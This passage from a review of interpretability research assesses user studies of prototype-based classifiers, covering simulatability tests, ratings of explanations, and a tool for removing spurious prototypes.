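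Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiments to prevent this. They balanced the examples so that the model was wrong half the time, so recognising the true label didn't help people predict the model's output. They also measured how well each person could predict the output before and after seeing explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and some of them took part twice. The tasks used short excerpts from film reviews and a table of personal data for predicting income.

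Their prototype model gives each class the score of its single closest prototype. For film reviews, it has 40 prototypes per class. Participants saw the closest one, the class score, and up to six words that contributed most to the match. Hase and Bansal used two tests:

- In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the new inputs again.
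- In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with it.

On film reviews, the prototype explanations raised accuracy by 3.68 percentage points over both tests, from an average of about 63% for all participants. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +13 points, so the explanations may have had no effect or even lowered accuracy. With the film reviews and income data combined, accuracy rose by a statistically significant 9.53 points in the counterfactual test and fell by a non-significant 2.64 points in the forward test.

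Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. That would favor prototype classifiers, which normally present them this way. But the 9.53-point result was the only significant one among ten comparisons (five explanation methods in two tests each). Even if none of the methods had any effect, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%, treating the comparisons as independent. The finding deserves a larger study on text alone.

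A prototype helped with the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive. The prototype was another backhanded compliment, about a film that "isn't a great movie" but is "perfectly acceptable", and the explanation highlighted "but" and "funny". The edited review kept both words, so a reader could infer that the model would still classify it as positive. With explanations from either the prototype model or LIME, a method that gives each word a weight, five of six answers were correct, up from three of six.

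The other review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The edited version replaced these phrases with "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the model's prediction changed to negative. The prototype was a review that praised a director for working around the sappier parts of a screenplay. It had no highlighted words and gave readers no way to tell which edits would matter. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 answers were correct.

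Xie and colleagues report a more favourable result for Proto-lm. On film reviews and a task about whether a sentence answers a question, participants reproduced its decisions more often when shown its prototypes than when shown explanations from three post hoc methods, including LIME. But participants predicted the decision for the same text that was explained. If a review comes with several negative training reviews, a reader can easily guess its label without understanding why those reviews matched. For this reason, Hase and Bansal used separate examples for explanation and testing in their forward test.

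Since studies with people are slow, researchers have started to use language models as substitute readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model that can classify a text well by itself may predict another model's output without using the explanation. The paper balances correct and wrong predictions, as Hase and Bansal do, but it would still be risky to treat a language model's score as evidence that a person would benefit.

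### Liking an explanation

People seem to want explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. The same participants had struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones. After they saw their results, their average rating of how well they understood the method fell from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good".

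Hase and Bansal tested whether people can recognise a helpful explanation by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On film reviews, prototypes averaged 4.45, slightly below LIME's 4.78. On the income data, prototypes had the lowest rating of the five methods, at 4.20, even though they had done best in the counterfactual tests overall.

In those tests, participants rated an explanation and then predicted the model's output for the edited input. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Ratings could still be weakly related to usefulness, but a designer couldn't rely on them to choose between explanations.

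This limits what we can conclude from the other half of the ProtoryNet survey, in which Hong and colleagues asked how easy it was to choose a matching prototype. People generally found it easier with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, which is plausible because a sentence takes less time to read than a review. But easier reading doesn't necessarily help people predict the model's output or notice its mistakes.

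The same caution applies to the labels that Claude Sonnet 4 writes in *Prototype Language Models*. The paper presents them as a way to make browsing easier and doesn't test whether they help people predict what the model will do. There doesn't seem to be any user study of a text prototype classifier from 2025 or 2026.

### Finding and removing bad prototypes

The best evidence that prototypes help people comes from a study in which participants knew exactly what to look for. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) put a coloured square on the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. A ProtoPNet trained on these photographs learned some prototypes that responded to the squares instead of the birds. Participants looked through its 1,509 prototypes and removed those that focused entirely on a square.

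Removing a prototype can reduce accuracy, so the tool, Proto-RSet, chooses new weights for the remaining ones. It keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and considers every set of weights for the linear layer that works nearly as well as the best one. If $w^*$ is the best set of weights, $\ell(w^*)$ its loss on the training data, and $\theta$ the highest loss that is acceptable, the alternatives are approximately all the $w$ that satisfy

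$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\;\le\;\theta-\ell(w^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction away from $w^*$. The usable models form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around $w^*$. Removing prototype $j$ means requiring $w_j=0$, which defines a plane. Any point where this plane crosses the ellipsoid is a usable model without that prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the tool reports that removing the prototype would reduce accuracy too much. The check takes seconds because it requires no retraining.

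In the main analysis, 31 people used Proto-RSet to remove an average of 80.8 prototypes each in 33.6 minutes. Accuracy on photographs without squares fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points when the same prototypes were deleted without adjusting the other weights. An earlier tool that retrains the network preserved accuracy on average, but much less consistently, and it needed 93.7 minutes of computation to Proto-RSet's 2.1.

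These results come from the more successful participants. Of the 51 people who finished the task, Donnelly and colleagues rejected 20 for finding two or fewer of the 27 prototypes that clearly showed a square, or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs with no square. Only four people earned the bonus for finding all 27 within half an hour. The average of 80.8 removals is three times the 27 clear cases, so people evidently removed many prototypes that showed a square along with something else.

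The study shows that people without training can find a conspicuous fault after someone has described it to them, but discovering an unknown fault is harder. It is also unclear how much the model improved, since its accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't rise. Testing it on photographs with misleading squares, such as one species with the colour of square used for another, would show whether it had stopped using the squares.

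Donnelly and colleagues also tried the tool on a skin cancer classifier, choosing the prototypes themselves. They removed nine of its 21 prototypes because these lay outside the lesion or duplicated others, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned them against removing a tenth, which also seemed to focus on the wrong thing. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, which shows that a prototype can be important to the model even if it makes no sense to a person.

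Proto-RSet needs only a linear layer on top of similarity scores, so it should also work for text models such as ProSeNet and Proto-Trex, though not for ProtoryNet, whose scores go through an LSTM. Nobody seems to have tried it on text. An obvious test would be to look for prototypes that respond to a news agency's credit line. People could find these harder to identify than prototypes that respond to coloured squares, because a square can fill the whole marked patch, whereas "(Reuters)" is one word in a sentence about something else.

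In the ProtoryNet survey, Hong and colleagues taught each participant how either ProtoryNet or ProSeNet works, then showed them three wrong predictions and asked which prototype had caused each one. Participants were right more often with ProtoryNet, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for non-technical participants.

The example questions in the paper suggest that the task didn't require much understanding of similarity. In one, ProtoryNet had misclassified an angry review of a car repair as positive. It had matched "Unbelievable!" to the prototype "but eh", which had a sentiment of 0.683, while the other two prototypes had sentiments of 0.005 and 0.198. A participant could explain the mistake by picking the only prototype with a positive sentiment.

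The ProSeNet version of this question was confusing for another reason. Participants had learned to work out ProSeNet's weighted sum, with negative prototypes counting against positive ones. For the three prototypes in the question, that gives

$$0.732\times0.784-0.718\times0.445-0.715\times0.751\approx-0.28$$

This score is negative, but according to the question, the model predicted positive. Presumably other prototypes, which participants couldn't see, made the difference. Also, one of the prototypes labelled negative was a glowing review that begins "Exceeded my expectations!" Problems like these, as well as the longer prototypes that Hong and colleagues point to, may explain why people did worse with ProSeNet.

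### What readers already know about the task

The image and text results are hard to compare directly because readers bring different knowledge to each task. Most people can see whether two wings look alike, but they can't name 200 species of birds. Birds are therefore a good subject for testing explanations, since participants can't easily work out the answer on their own. Participants may do better with familiar objects. In *ProDG* (2026), which generates image prototypes for existing models, participants used the prototypes to tell apart classes of everyday ImageNet photographs significantly better than chance.

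Nearly everyone can recognise the sentiment of a film or restaurant review without help, so an explanation can add little to a reader's own judgement. Its main use is to show when the model's answer will differ from theirs. A study that includes too few of the model's mistakes will mostly measure how well people understand reviews.

Propaganda falls in between. Participants in the ProtoTEx study could read every sentence, but they needed definitions and examples of four propaganda techniques, and they got only 59% right on their own. They had more to gain from a good explanation than readers of reviews do, but they were less able to notice a bad one. This may be why they did badly on the sentences the model got wrong. A prototype classifier for legal or medical documents would put non-experts in a similar position.

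Some of the image experiments would be easy to repeat on text. *ProtoSSL* (2026) adapted the questions from Davoodi and colleagues to heart recordings, asking whether a prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the patient's recording. Researchers could ask readers the same two questions about training sentences. Nobody appears to have measured what share of a text model's prototypes people find acceptable.

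The distinction task from HIVE would be harder to adapt. It works for birds because participants can't tell which species a patch belongs to once the name is hidden. Hiding the label of a restaurant review wouldn't have the same effect, because anyone who reads "Food was terrible" can tell it is negative. A text version could instead show readers several reviews the model had classified, along with their prototypes, and ask which classifications were wrong. To test whether the prototypes helped, it would also need a group of readers who saw the same reviews and predictions without the prototypes.
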